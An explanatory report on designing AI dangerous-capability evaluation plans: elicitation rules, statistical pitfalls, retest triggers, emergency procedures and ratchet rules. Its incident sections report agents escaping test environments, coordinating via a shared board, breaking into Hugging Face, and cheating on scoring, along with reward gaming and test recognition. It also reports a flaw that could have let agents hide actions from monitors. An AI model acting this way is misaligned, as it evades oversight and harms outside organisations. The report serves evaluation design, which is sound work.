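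Scaffolds can matter as much as budgets. In a preregistered study, *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five models with three scaffolds on 139 general-assistant questions. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 14 points higher with its best scaffold than with its worst, or 28 points higher when runs affected by a software fault are excluded. The gap for GPT-5.5 was 6 points. One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the difference. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold.

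Newer elicitation methods don't always help. In METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026), the developers' own coding scaffolds did no better than METR's default ones for Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5. Results are mixed for *compaction*, which replaces the earlier part of a long run with a summary. *You don't need long context* (2026) reports that compaction raised the TerminalBench score of Opus 4.5, by then a year old, at every setting tried. But in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (2026), no other form of compaction consistently beat the default, in which the model writes its own summary.

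Older estimates of the gains from elicitation were also large. Starace cites a forecast in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, solved 33% of a set of software problems with light elicitation and 62.2% with heavy elicitation. AISI repeated an earlier estimate that such methods can improve a model as much as five to twenty times the training compute would. Neither figure is a good guide to current models.

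A model's score may stop rising before the institute has found the model's limit. The model may recognise the test and behave differently, or hold back on purpose, and in either case more elicitation effort may not raise the score. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science warns that a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

### Three rules for the plan

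The parties could freeze the elicitation method when they sign the agreement, set a minimum effort that testers may exceed, or require the best method known on the test date.

| Rule | Comparability | Cost | False reassurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Freeze the method | High, since every model gets the same treatment | Lowest | Rises as attackers' methods improve |
| Set a minimum | Good for runs at the minimum | The minimum plus any extra effort | Depends on who may exceed the minimum |
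| Require the best known method | Low, unless testers also repeat an old method | Highest | Lowest, if the parties can settle which method is best |

*"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target* (2026) argues for holding the method fixed when ranking models, but attackers won't keep to that method. The model described earlier, which solves 15% of the tasks with harness A and 35% with a better one, would still pass about two times in five under the limit of 28 solved tasks.

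AISI found that newer models gain more from extra computing than older ones, so a fixed computing budget can understate ability by more with each generation.

Setting a minimum fixes this only if somebody wants to exceed it. The developer usually doesn't, so the plan has to give that right to the institute. AISI is trying to define "minimum informative budgets" by checking whether extra computing still lets a model solve harder tasks. McFadyen and colleagues use a related measure of how fast the score is still rising when the tokens run out:

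$$g=\frac{y(B)-y(B/2)}{\log_{10}2},$$

where $y(B)$ is the score at budget $B$. The result is in points per tenfold increase in budget, and they call growth weak when it is below 1. Suppose a model solves 16.5% of the tasks at 25 million tokens and 18% at 50 million. Then $g$ is about 5, and if the trend continued the model would solve about 23% at 500 million. All ten models that they examined on AISI's short cyber tasks were still above 1 at the cap of 50 million tokens. For tasks like these, a score at that budget is a lower bound.

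The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to requiring the best known method. According to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025), companies that sign the code must use at least state-of-the-art elicitation, matched to what potential misusers could do. The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) allows a less advanced method if it can conclusively rule out the risk. That exception should rarely apply to a score just under a threshold, because the score may be low only because the method was weak.

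Skilled time is a tighter constraint on this rule than the cost of computing. The average run in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* cost around $10 at 50 million tokens, so running each of the 200 tasks once would cost about $2,000. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two models. But according to Charnock and colleagues, AISI and another outside tester, Apollo, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. An institute with so little time has to do most of its tuning on older models before the new one arrives.

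The third rule seems best for a danger test, with an agreed minimum in case the search for better methods goes badly. The plan also needs a closing date for new methods and a trial to decide which is best, like the one in the entry for replacing harness A. The institute can also run the frozen method once, for perhaps another $2,000, to keep scores comparable over time.

### The trouble with taking the best score

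If the institute tries several methods on the 200 tasks and reports the highest score, it will overstate what the model can do. Suppose that it tries five equally good methods and the model's true rate is 20% with each. The standard deviation of each score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.2\times0.8}{200}}\approx 2.83\text{ points}.$$

The highest of five independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.163 standard deviations above the mean. If each of five methods has a true score of 20% and its measured score has a standard deviation of 2.83 points, the expected best score is $20+1.163\times2.83\approx23.3\%$, which is 3.3 points too high. With 20 methods it would be 5.3 points too high, so an institute with enough staff to try more methods would make the same model look more dangerous. If the methods share the same tasks and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the excess for five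 methods falls to about 2.3 points.

This error is on the cautious side, but it still does harm. A safe model with a true rate of 10% passes about 97% of the time when one method is used, and 86% when the highest score from five methods counts. If it failed, its developer would have a fair complaint, and might use the same complaint to dismiss a score that really was alarming.

As with harnesses, the institute chooses the method on practice tasks, then runs only that method on held-out tasks. If the five methods are equally good, the winner's score on 100 practice tasks will be about 4.7 points too high on average, so the institute discards it. Choosing the winner this way doesn't inflate its score on the held-out tasks, where its expected score is 20%.

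Choosing the method by its results on practice tasks also gains most of the available benefit when the methods differ. Suppose one of five methods would get the model to solve 25% of the tasks and the other four only 15%. If errors are independent, comparing the methods on 100 practice tasks identifies the best one about nine times in ten. With the chosen method, the model passes the held-out test about 4% of the time. It would have passed about 31% of the time if the parties had frozen one of the five at random when they signed.

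The held-out tasks work only once. If the institute dislikes the result, adjusts the prompt and runs them again, they have become practice tasks.

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science recommends setting aside two to five items for exploring, 70–80% for tuning and 20–30% for the final evaluation. It calls these percentages a rule of thumb, and they would work badly for the hypothetical plan. If the institute kept 50 of the 200 tasks for the final evaluation, a model would pass only if it solved four or fewer, and a safe model with a true solve rate of 10% would pass 43% of the time. The institute should write extra practice tasks and keep all 200 for the final evaluation.

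However, an attacker may be able to try all five methods on the same target and check the results. If each method independently solves 20% of the tasks, that attacker can solve about 67%. This is a real ability that splitting the tasks won't remove, so the plan has to state how many attempts its threshold allows.

### When a better method appears after a model has passed

Suppose the model solves 10% of the tasks in January, using the best method then known, and the developer releases it without extra safeguards. In June someone publishes a scaffold that lets the same model solve 25%. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that better scaffolding can make new protections necessary even if the model stays the same. Nobody cheated or broke the plan, and the January result should remain on record, but it no longer justifies leaving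 out the safeguards.

The plan could require a retest when any of these happens:

- On the practice tasks, the released model does significantly better with a new public method than with the one used in its last test.
- Computing becomes cheap enough for attackers to afford four times the largest budget tested.
- The developer gives users new tools or lets them fine-tune the model.
- Six months pass without a test.

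The first check is cheap because the model already exists and 100 practice tasks would cost about $1,000 at AISI's average. If the new method outperforms the old one, the institute runs it on tasks held out from its development. A retest can take away a pass but can't grant one, so it never adds to false reassurance, but it gives a safe model more chances to fail by luck. A model with a 3% chance of failing each time has an 11% chance of failing at least one of four retests, which is a reason not to retest for every small improvement.

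A retest helps most when the developer still controls the model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can add safeguards within days. Once a company has published the model's weights (the files needed to run it), nobody can recall the copies.

### How a margin buys time

The parties can also require a score well below the danger threshold, so that a pass still holds if elicitation later improves somewhat. The jump from 15% to 35% is an increase of about 1.1 on the log-odds scale from the previous section. Subtracting 1.1 from the log-odds of the 20% threshold gives a rate of about 7.6%. A model that scores below this rate would stay under the threshold after one jump of that size, assuming that the gain in log-odds is the same for every model.

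This margin makes a small test hard to pass. To keep the chance of false reassurance at 2.5%, the institute could pass a model only if it solved at most 7 of the 200 tasks. A model with a true solve rate of 5% would pass about one time in five. With 1,000 tasks, the limit would be 59, and the same model would pass about nine times in ten.

Steadier improvement also uses up a margin. AISI found that success on cyber tasks rose by about the same number of percentage points each time the token budget doubled. In its example, a model solves 5% of tasks at 2 million tokens and 30% at 50 million, a gain of about 5.4 points per doubling. At that rate, a model at 11% would reach 20% after 1.7 doublings. If the price of computing halved every six months, an attacker with a fixed sum to spend would reach 20% in about ten months.

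A margin therefore needs an expiry date. In its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max report*, METR based its judgement that further development would pose low risk on an aggressive extrapolation of the time-horizon trend over six months. METR couldn't rule out a sharp break in that trend, so the plan needs the other triggers as well as an expiry date.

### What developers have committed to

Developers' safety frameworks are mostly vaguer than this. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve of them against 65 criteria drawn from risk management in other industries. The median score was 18% and the highest, Anthropic's, was 34%. They argue that thresholds should include safety margins because dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, but found that companies often defined thresholds in unmeasurable words such as "severe".

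Some early frameworks had retesting rules. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a new full assessment once six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and other elicitation had built up. In its May 2024 framework, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Both companies have since revised these documents.

System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, describe how each model was tested but don't necessarily commit developers to testing the next one the same way. The Future of Life Institute's comparison lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and five attempts per question in some tests for biological and similar weapons. Such details help readers interpret a low score.

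California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, although Stelling and colleagues say it is unclear what would count as a violation. Many of the frameworks they read use phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" when describing important actions. A promise to retest "as appropriate" would be almost impossible to break, so the triggers and the expiry date need to be in the plan that the developer signs with the institute.

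## What should happen when a new hazard appears during training?

Retest triggers and expiry dates help only with hazards that the plan already covers. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each disclosed that models had broken into other organisations' computers during tests of hacking ability. Neither company added a test of whether a model would attack outsiders without being asked until afterwards.

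### OpenAI and Hugging Face

ExploitGym is a set of 898 tasks in which a model has to exploit software flaws. OpenAI ran it in isolated environments with the usual safeguards off, to measure its models' maximum capabilities. Some *agents* (models working on their own with tools) got stuck, left messages for one another on a shared server, and used that server to reach the internet. They then looked for answers in the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the accompanying technical report.

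| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team saw an agent using the message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alert; staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the run need not stop |
| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that agents had taken control of the server, and OpenAI took it offline |
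| 6 July | OpenAI told the maker of the server software about the flaw |
| 7 July | Cyber evaluations resumed; agents were back on the internet the next day |
| 11–13 July | Agents broke into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | Another alert led OpenAI to begin stopping ExploitGym runs |
| 20 July | OpenAI found the connection, told Hugging Face and blocked ExploitGym completely |
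| 21 July | OpenAI told the public |
| 23–25 July | OpenAI shut down the family of research models mainly responsible |

OpenAI began stopping the runs about five and a half hours after the alert on 19 July. The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the break-in, and the staff who investigated it had already found the message board. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several signs OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

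None of this would have shown up in the ExploitGym score. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating. They kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed that OpenAI's scoring program also checked how they had found it.

In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it had paused reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also said it would revise its Preparedness Framework, the document that sets its danger thresholds.

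### Anthropic's pause and OpenAI's second one

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. On 30 July, Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models had got into real systems because an outside tester's environment was mistakenly connected to the internet. Anthropic reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed. On 4 August, AISI reported a separate incident in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions online during a test in which internet access was intentional.

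Anthropic paused outside cyber evaluations of unreleased models for "several weeks", according to Reuters, and its own evaluations more briefly. Outside testing had resumed by 31 August under conditions set out in Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). Testers should normally run models without internet access, check the environment before every evaluation, confirm that each task has a solution, and have a monitor that can end a run.

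In September, another OpenAI model reached the internet during training because of a network configuration error. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the company's monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI paused training of its most capable models. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), the company resumed training on 1 October, after fixing flaws that its own agents had found while trying to break out, and announced the resumption on 23 October.

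OpenAI also held back a model called GPT-6.1 Astra. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November 2026) gives this as an example of taking more time to meet its safety standards.

### Contain, notify, amend

The rules on urgent safety measures in drug trials let a sponsor protect participants first, report within days and apply for approval afterwards. An evaluation plan could use the same order:

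| Step | Deadline | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| Contain | 30 minutes after a serious alert that nobody can explain | Stop the run, cut network access, and keep the weights and records |
| Notify | 24 hours, with a written account within 7 days | Tell the institute and any outsiders affected |
| Amend | 14 days | Propose a test for the hazard and any longer restriction |

Counting from 20 July, OpenAI would have met the deadline for notifying Hugging Face. It announced that it would revise its framework 29 days after that date, later than the table allows. But the worst delay was earlier, when about eight weeks passed between the first sighting in late May and the decision to block the evaluation. The clock should therefore start when any employee sees the behaviour, even if nobody understands it yet.

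Under that rule, an institute would have heard about the message board in May. It might not have demanded a halt, since OpenAI's staff, who could see the activity, thought in June that the run could continue. But it would at least have had a reason to ask about the board before testing resumed on 7 July.

The 30 minutes come from a rule that OpenAI adopted after the attack. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can establish within that time that the alert is false. Under this rule, the staff on 27 June would have needed a reason to let the run continue, rather than a reason to stop it. The rule will sometimes stop harmless work. Monitoring also uses about a fifth as much computing as the work being monitored, OpenAI estimates.

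Containment can also mean undoing some training. In February, Anthropic discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was gaming its rewards.

The developer should move a dangerous model to restricted storage instead of deleting it. The Decoder reported that METR wants independent investigators to be able to run the models involved and reproduce their behaviour. This is possible with OpenAI's research models because OpenAI moved them to restricted storage.

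Notification takes longer when nobody knows who was affected. By late October, after months of reviewing old records, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. Anthropic found its incidents only because it searched for them. When one developer reports a new hazard, the institute should therefore ask the other developers it works with to search their records too.

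The institute should also decide which events an investigation covers. To produce *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), three investigators worked at OpenAI for a total of six days. OpenAI defined the incident as lasting from 7 to 13 July. Those dates exclude the warnings in May and June, which matter most for judging how the company responded.

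### Why can't the discovery also be the test?

OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, and that single attack is enough to justify stopping them. But it doesn't show how often such behaviour would occur in other conditions, or whether a later fix has worked.

The rate observed when a hazard is first detected tends to overstate how common it is, just as the best score from several elicitation methods overstates ability. Suppose a developer reviews 200 runs from each of ten checkpoints, and every checkpoint has a true rate of 4% for escaping its test environment. The worst checkpoint will show about 6% by chance. If the developer then applies a fix that does nothing and retests that checkpoint, the rate will be about 4%, and the fix will appear to have prevented a third of the escapes.

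The observation becomes even less useful as a test once the developer has used it to make improvements. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company paused employees' access to a long-running model because of failures that its existing evaluations had missed. OpenAI turned those failures into new evaluations and used them to improve the model before restoring limited access. Because the new evaluations were used to improve the model, a good score on them can't show on its own that the model is safe. OpenAI also found that better scores led to safer behaviour in real use, which is stronger evidence because it comes from outside the test.

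OpenAI replayed the July activity through its new monitoring system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before they reached Hugging Face's systems. But OpenAI had used the incident to make its monitors better at recognising this kind of behaviour, so the replay was an easy test. The September alert is better evidence, because nobody could have adjusted the system to fit an escape that hadn't happened yet. However, it is only one case, and it doesn't show how many escapes the system misses.

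### From an observation to an appendix

Suppose the model in the hypothetical plan leaves its test environment, as OpenAI's agents did. The plan sets a threshold for how many of 200 cyber tasks the model may solve, but doesn't cover leaving the test environment. The developer first imposes a *provisional measure*, such as running the model only without internet access. A single observation can justify this measure, because it prevents harm while the parties find out more.

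Next, the institute writes down a hypothesis that a test could disprove. OpenAI's investigation suggests that the hypothesis could be that, given an impossible task and a large reasoning budget, the model tries to leave its environment in at least 1% of runs. No model had solved 198 of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents were therefore about 47 times as likely to discuss an unsolved task as any other task. Agents that did more reasoning were also more likely to use the board.

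The institute then needs tasks that the developer hasn't seen and can't use for training. They should differ from the original incident in the software, the server and the kind of answer required, or the developer could pass by blocking only the route used in that incident. Anthropic has added a hacking task with no permitted solution to its pre-release tests. Such a task belongs in a separate, carefully sealed test, because Anthropic now wants ordinary cyber evaluations to contain only solvable tasks. Using only solvable tasks makes those evaluations safer to run but removes the condition that seems to provoke the behaviour.

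A new test also has to be able to detect the hazard. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments that allowed cheating, then put it through simulations based partly on the OpenAI incident. That model broke out of its simulated environment and attacked simulated outsiders, while the models Anthropic had released didn't misbehave to the same degree. An institute could check its own test on a model like this, or on the locked-up model from the original incident. If neither tries to escape, a clean result for the new model means little. (In Anthropic's simulations, another language model made up the results of every action, so a model might behave differently with real tools.)

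The parties should set the threshold before anyone runs the tasks. With the hypothesis above and a permitted false reassurance rate of 2.5%, the model would pass if it made no attempt to escape in 368 runs, since

$$0.99^{368}\approx 0.025.$$

A model that tries to escape in only 0.2% of runs would still fail the evaluation about half the time. A limit of 1% may also be too lenient, because it would allow about 50 attempts in 5,000 runs. The institute would need about 3,700 runs without an escape attempt to rule out a rate of 0.1% or more.

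This calculation requires the runs to be independent, and OpenAI's weren't. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, writes that about 1,200 agents were involved, all in supposedly separate environments. Once one agent found a way out, it could tell the others. The institute must therefore isolate every run, or count any group of agents that can communicate as a single run.

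Finally, the hypothesis, tasks and threshold become a new appendix to the plan. Whoever writes this amendment knows about the incident but not the results that will count. The provisional measure stays in place until the model passes.

### Could emergencies become routine?

A procedure that lets people act before review is tempting to use even when there is no emergency. OpenAI paused training twice within a few months, and by November it described pauses as part of how it sets the pace of development. A developer or institute could start calling any inconvenient part of the plan an emergency.

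Frequent use of emergency powers isn't always abuse, however. If the parties stop runs three times for the same reason, they should write that reason into the plan as an adaptation with its own trigger, so they no longer need emergency powers to respond to it. OpenAI's newer requirement for a safety review before a model moves to its next stage works this way.

The greater risk is that an emergency helps the developer avoid a bad result. Both companies stopped tests of dangerous abilities to contain the hazard. If a developer could halt the cyber test after 100 of the 200 tasks and then release the model because it had never crossed the threshold, it would have a reason to find emergencies. The plan should treat an interrupted test as unfinished and require the safeguards until the model has completed the whole test without crossing the threshold.

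Emergency changes should be able to restrict the model but never relax a threshold. Raising the 20% threshold to 25% protects nobody from immediate danger, so it can wait for ordinary approval. Restrictions are harder to handle when they also lower the score. Cutting off internet access makes a test safer, but the model may then fail tasks that an attacker with internet access could use it to solve. An institute that has to test under such restrictions can still act on a high score, but it shouldn't accept a low one as a pass until a bridging run on an older model shows how much the restrictions reduce the score.

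Expiry dates limit how long a measure can avoid review, but a measure may expire while the danger remains. Former OpenAI board member Helen Toner argues, in Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), that slowing down should mean allowing enough time to meet reasonable safety standards, with no fixed delay. A developer could wait out restrictions that ended automatically after 30 days, but if restrictions lasted until the institute had finished a new test, a slow institute could delay a safe model for months.

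As a reasonable compromise, the emergency measure could lapse after 30 days unless the institute renews it in writing. The renewal would state what evidence is missing and when the institute expects to have it, so the developer knows what it has to do. Anthropic did something similar in April, when it froze changes to its training environments for about a month. It flagged more than 10% of the environments in use and let them back in only after someone had fixed them.

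Someone other than the developer should also confirm that it has met the conditions. On 22 October, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, reported several vulnerabilities they had found in OpenAI's systems earlier in the year. One could have let agents hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed every vulnerability affecting the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified this. Under an agreed plan, the institute should try the same escape routes itself before it lifts the restrictions.

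## Should revisions only be allowed to make a plan stricter?

As argued in the last section, emergency changes should be able to restrict a model but never relax a threshold. A *ratchet rule* extends that limit to every revision, so the parties may adopt a revision only if it makes no model more likely to avoid the safeguards than under the old plan.

The best argument for a ratchet is that nobody has to judge the developer's motives. Take the developer that found leaked solutions only after its model had scored 22%, and asked to drop the affected tasks so that the score would fall below the threshold. The institute can't easily find out whether the developer would have searched for leaks after a lower score. Under a ratchet it doesn't need to know, because it would refuse the request either way. A developer that knows this gains nothing by looking for an excuse to loosen the plan.

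An overly strict plan costs the developer money for unnecessary safeguards, while an overly lenient one may leave out safeguards and contribute to irreversible harm.

Allowing only stricter revisions doesn't stop the institute from rationalising, though. If the institute expected a high score and the model solved only 18%, it could lower the threshold to 17% so that the model exceeds it. A stricter threshold should therefore apply only to tests that haven't started.

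### When is one plan stricter than another?

Lowering the threshold from 20% to 15% and changing nothing else clearly makes the plan stricter. So does adding another test that the model must pass. But many revisions change several things at once.

In the earlier example, a plan requires safeguards for any model that solves 80% of a set of tasks, and a score of about 35% on a harder set shows the same ability. If the developer switched to the harder tasks with a threshold of 45%, the plan would become looser, even though the tasks are harder and the number is lower. A model that solves 45% of the new tasks would solve about 86% of the old ones, so some models would avoid safeguards that the old plan required. A threshold of 25% would be stricter than the original, because it corresponds to about 71% on the old tasks. The bridging run in that example could only place the equivalent threshold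 between 29% and 42%, so nobody could say whether a threshold of 35% was stricter or looser.

Improving a test can also make it look looser. With 200 cyber tasks and a permitted false reassurance rate of 2.5%, a model passes if it solves at most 14% of them. With 1,000 tasks, the maximum passing score rises to about 17%, because chance affects the results of a larger test less. A safe model with a true rate of 16% would then pass about nine times in ten instead of one time in four, while a dangerous model with a true rate of 22% would pass even less often than before. A rule against raising the maximum passing score would forbid this improvement, so the parties should hold the false reassurance rate constant and let the passing score change.

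Thresholds written in words are even harder to compare. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), the company's framework for catastrophic risks, has a threshold for models that could significantly help a team make chemical or biological weapons far more damaging than COVID-19. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the weapons need only be about as damaging as COVID-19, but the model must be able to replace a world-leading specialist whom the team would otherwise have to recruit. The newer threshold covers more weapons but requires more help from the model, so a model could cross either threshold without crossing the other.

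### What a strict ratchet costs

Suppose the answer checker accepts any answer on 10 of the 200 cyber tasks. A safe model that solves 10% of the other tasks also gets credit for those 10, and its chance of passing falls from about 97% to a little under half. Repairing the checker would lower scores and make the test easier to pass, so a strict ratchet forbids it. The parties could write a narrower ratchet that permits corrections, but then someone has to decide whether a proposed correction is genuine, which is the judgement the ratchet was supposed to make unnecessary.

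False alarms also become more likely if the parties can add tests but never remove them. Suppose they start with one test and add another every three months, and a safe model has a 3% chance of failing each one. If the results are independent, the model's chance of failing at least one of $n$ tests is $1-0.97^n$.

| Time since signing | Number of tests | Chance that a safe model fails at least one |
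|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 3% |
| 1 year | 5 | 14% |
| 3 years | 13 | 33% |
| 5 years | 21 | 47% |

After five years, almost half of safe models would need the safeguards. Once safe models can cross the threshold on even one old test, nearly every model needs them.

Developers will anticipate this and agree to a looser plan at the start. Suppose that after a year the parties will learn that the right threshold is 15%, 20% or 25%, each equally likely. If they start at 20% and can only make the plan stricter, there is a one-in-three chance that it will stay too strict permanently. The developer can therefore insist in good faith on starting at 25%, the loosest of the three, because the parties can correct any mistake by tightening it later. Until they do, there is a two-in-three chance that the threshold is too loose.

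### A legal ratchet with exceptions

Under the US Clean Water Act, a factory or sewage plant needs a permit that limits what it may discharge into a river. Congress added the Act's anti-backsliding rule, section 402(o), in 1987, according to Elder's *Interim Guidance on Implementation of Section 402(o) Anti-backsliding Rules*. The Environmental Protection Agency's *NPDES Permit Writers’ Manual* (2010) explains how the rule works.

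The section forbids two kinds of loosening. Sometimes no national standard exists when an official writes a permit, so the official sets a limit by professional judgement. If the agency later issues a looser national standard, the plant generally has to keep the stricter limit. The section also forbids relaxing limits that come from a state's own standards, unless the change meets separate conditions that depend on how clean the river already is. Section 402(o) lists six exceptions, most of which have a rough counterpart in AI evaluation:

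| Exception | Possible counterpart in an AI evaluation plan |
|---|---|
| The plant has changed substantially | The developer removes tools that made the model more dangerous |
| New information would have justified a looser limit | Research shows that the tasks are much easier than real attacks |
| The official made a technical mistake or misread the law | The answer checker accepts wrong solutions |
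| Events beyond the plant's control, with no reasonable remedy | A fire destroys equipment that the safeguards need |
| The agency has modified the permit under certain other sections of the Act | None |
| The plant runs the required equipment properly but still can't meet the limit | The required safeguards turn out not to work well enough |

The exception for new information doesn't cover revised regulations, guidance or test methods. If a limit protects water quality, new information can justify relaxing it only if total pollution falls, and the exception for mistakes doesn't apply at all. No exception allows a limit so loose that the river would violate its water quality standards.

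In one of EPA's examples, a factory's permit allows 60 milligrams of suspended solids per litre, but the factory discharges 100 and asks for a limit of 100. The river does not meet its standard, but new modelling shows that it would if the factory discharged no more than 75. The agency may raise the limit to 75. The size of the increase depends on the river's standard, regardless of how much the factory discharges.

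An AI evaluation plan could usefully copy the exclusion of revised test methods, which would stop a developer from escaping a threshold by proposing a more lenient test. But repairing a faulty answer checker both corrects a mistake and revises the test method, so the plan would have to specify which rule applies. The plan shouldn't copy the exception for equipment that doesn't work well enough. A measurable standard for the river limits how far the agency can relax its requirements, whereas a developer whose safeguards failed would be asking to take a risk that nobody can measure as well.

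The procedure also favours tightening. If the government issues a stricter standard for a toxic pollutant, federal regulations on eCFR require the permitting official to start changing the permit. Minnesota's version of the rule, *Antibacksliding* (Minnesota Revisor, 2014), requires a plant that wants a looser limit to make the case for it.

The rule hasn't ended arguments about what counts as loosening. Mitchell Williams' *Clean Water Act Federal Appellate Court Addresses Anti-Backsliding Issue* describes a dispute over nitrogen and phosphorus limits in a New Mexico permit. The EPA's appeals board upheld the limits, which relied on a 2016 calculation of how much pollution the river could take, and the company that objected then lost in a federal appeals court in *Rio Hondo Land & Cattle Co., L.P. v. U.S. E.P.A*. Such cases show that permits can be challenged in court, but not whether the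 rule has made rivers cleaner.

The rule also affects what plants agree to. *Antibacksliding*, a legal article on section 402(o), likens a permit to a contract and advises plants to evaluate limits carefully before accepting them. In *City and County of San Francisco* (1993), the EPA's Environmental Appeals Board held that the rule didn't apply because no earlier permit had taken effect. A developer whose plan could only be made stricter would have the same reason to delay signing, since the restriction would start only once a plan existed.

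### How AI developers have loosened their frameworks

Developers' own safety frameworks have no such rule, and companies have both tightened and loosened them. Anthropic's changelog since 2024 includes these changes:

| Date | Change | Direction | Anthropic's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Allow up to six months' worth of elicitation improvements between full assessments, instead of three | Looser | Frequent assessments crowded out more thorough testing |
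| May 2025 | Stop requiring one security standard to protect against all sophisticated insiders | Looser | Theft by the few capable employees hardly affects the risks in question |
| February 2026 | Drop the general pledge to pause | Looser | One company can't control the overall risk |
| April 2026 | Let a separate oversight trust request outside reviews and approve the reviewers | Stricter | None given |
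| July 2026 | Guarantee the full risk report to at least 200 employees, instead of all staff with regular clearance | Looser | Some material is too sensitive to share so widely |

These reasons may all be sound, but some of the loosening followed failures to comply. In its history of the policy, Anthropic (2026) acknowledges finishing one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months. It also acknowledges that its tests in one domain weren't designed to establish the safety buffer the policy required, and the new version dropped the numerical buffer. Anthropic disclosed both failures and judged that they posed minimal risk, but outsiders can't tell whether Anthropic would have found the old requirements unreasonable if it had met them.

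The February 2026 rewrite made the largest change. Anthropic had described the policy as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless its safeguards kept the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it recommends for the whole industry, and it moves protection against theft by the most capable attackers into the recommendations. Anthropic still commits to delaying a highly capable model in two situations:

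- It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model. It would then delay until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it lost its lead.
- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has contained the risk. It would then delay until its own protections were at least as good.

The policy doesn't require a pause in the more likely case that some competitors are close behind and careless. Anthropic later added that it remains free to pause in that case.

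In the new policy, Anthropic argues that if careful companies stopped alone, the least careful would set the pace. In its announcement of the change, Anthropic (2026) also says its thresholds were more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong argument that the risk was low, but the results didn't show that the risk was high. It adds that government action had been slow and that a single company might be unable to put some of the strongest safeguards in place. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive told TIME that unilateral commitments didn't make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

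Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic broke promises that people had relied on when making important decisions. Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, points out in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the company could always revise the policy, but he concedes that it was easy to get the impression that its commitments were binding.

Both are partly right, because the old pledge had an exception that later became broader. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces the exception to the first version, under which Anthropic might loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless rival being about to cause a catastrophe. In the second version, a rival only had to be about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

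Williams and Freund worry that dropping the pledge makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that other companies will copy the loosening without the new reporting requirements that came with it. But they think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also relay an argument from Anthropic that the old policy gave it a reason not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, since doing so could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause. Any rule that only allows stricter revisions has this problem, because a developer that can't loosen the wording of a commitment has more reason to interpret it in its own favor.

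OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, allows OpenAI to adjust its own requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed. It would also have to acknowledge the adjustment publicly, judge that it didn't meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. The reasoning is that strict safeguards on one model prevent less harm if criminals can use another.

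Stelling and colleagues report a concern that such clauses let standards fall together, since each company that relaxes its standards lowers the baseline for the others. OpenAI's last condition only limits this fall, because the least careful company still determines how far OpenAI can relax its own standards. They attribute the opposing concern, that fixed thresholds put careful companies at a disadvantage, to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The Clean Water Act largely avoids this disadvantage by binding competing factories too, and none of its six exceptions lets a factory pollute more merely because a rival does.

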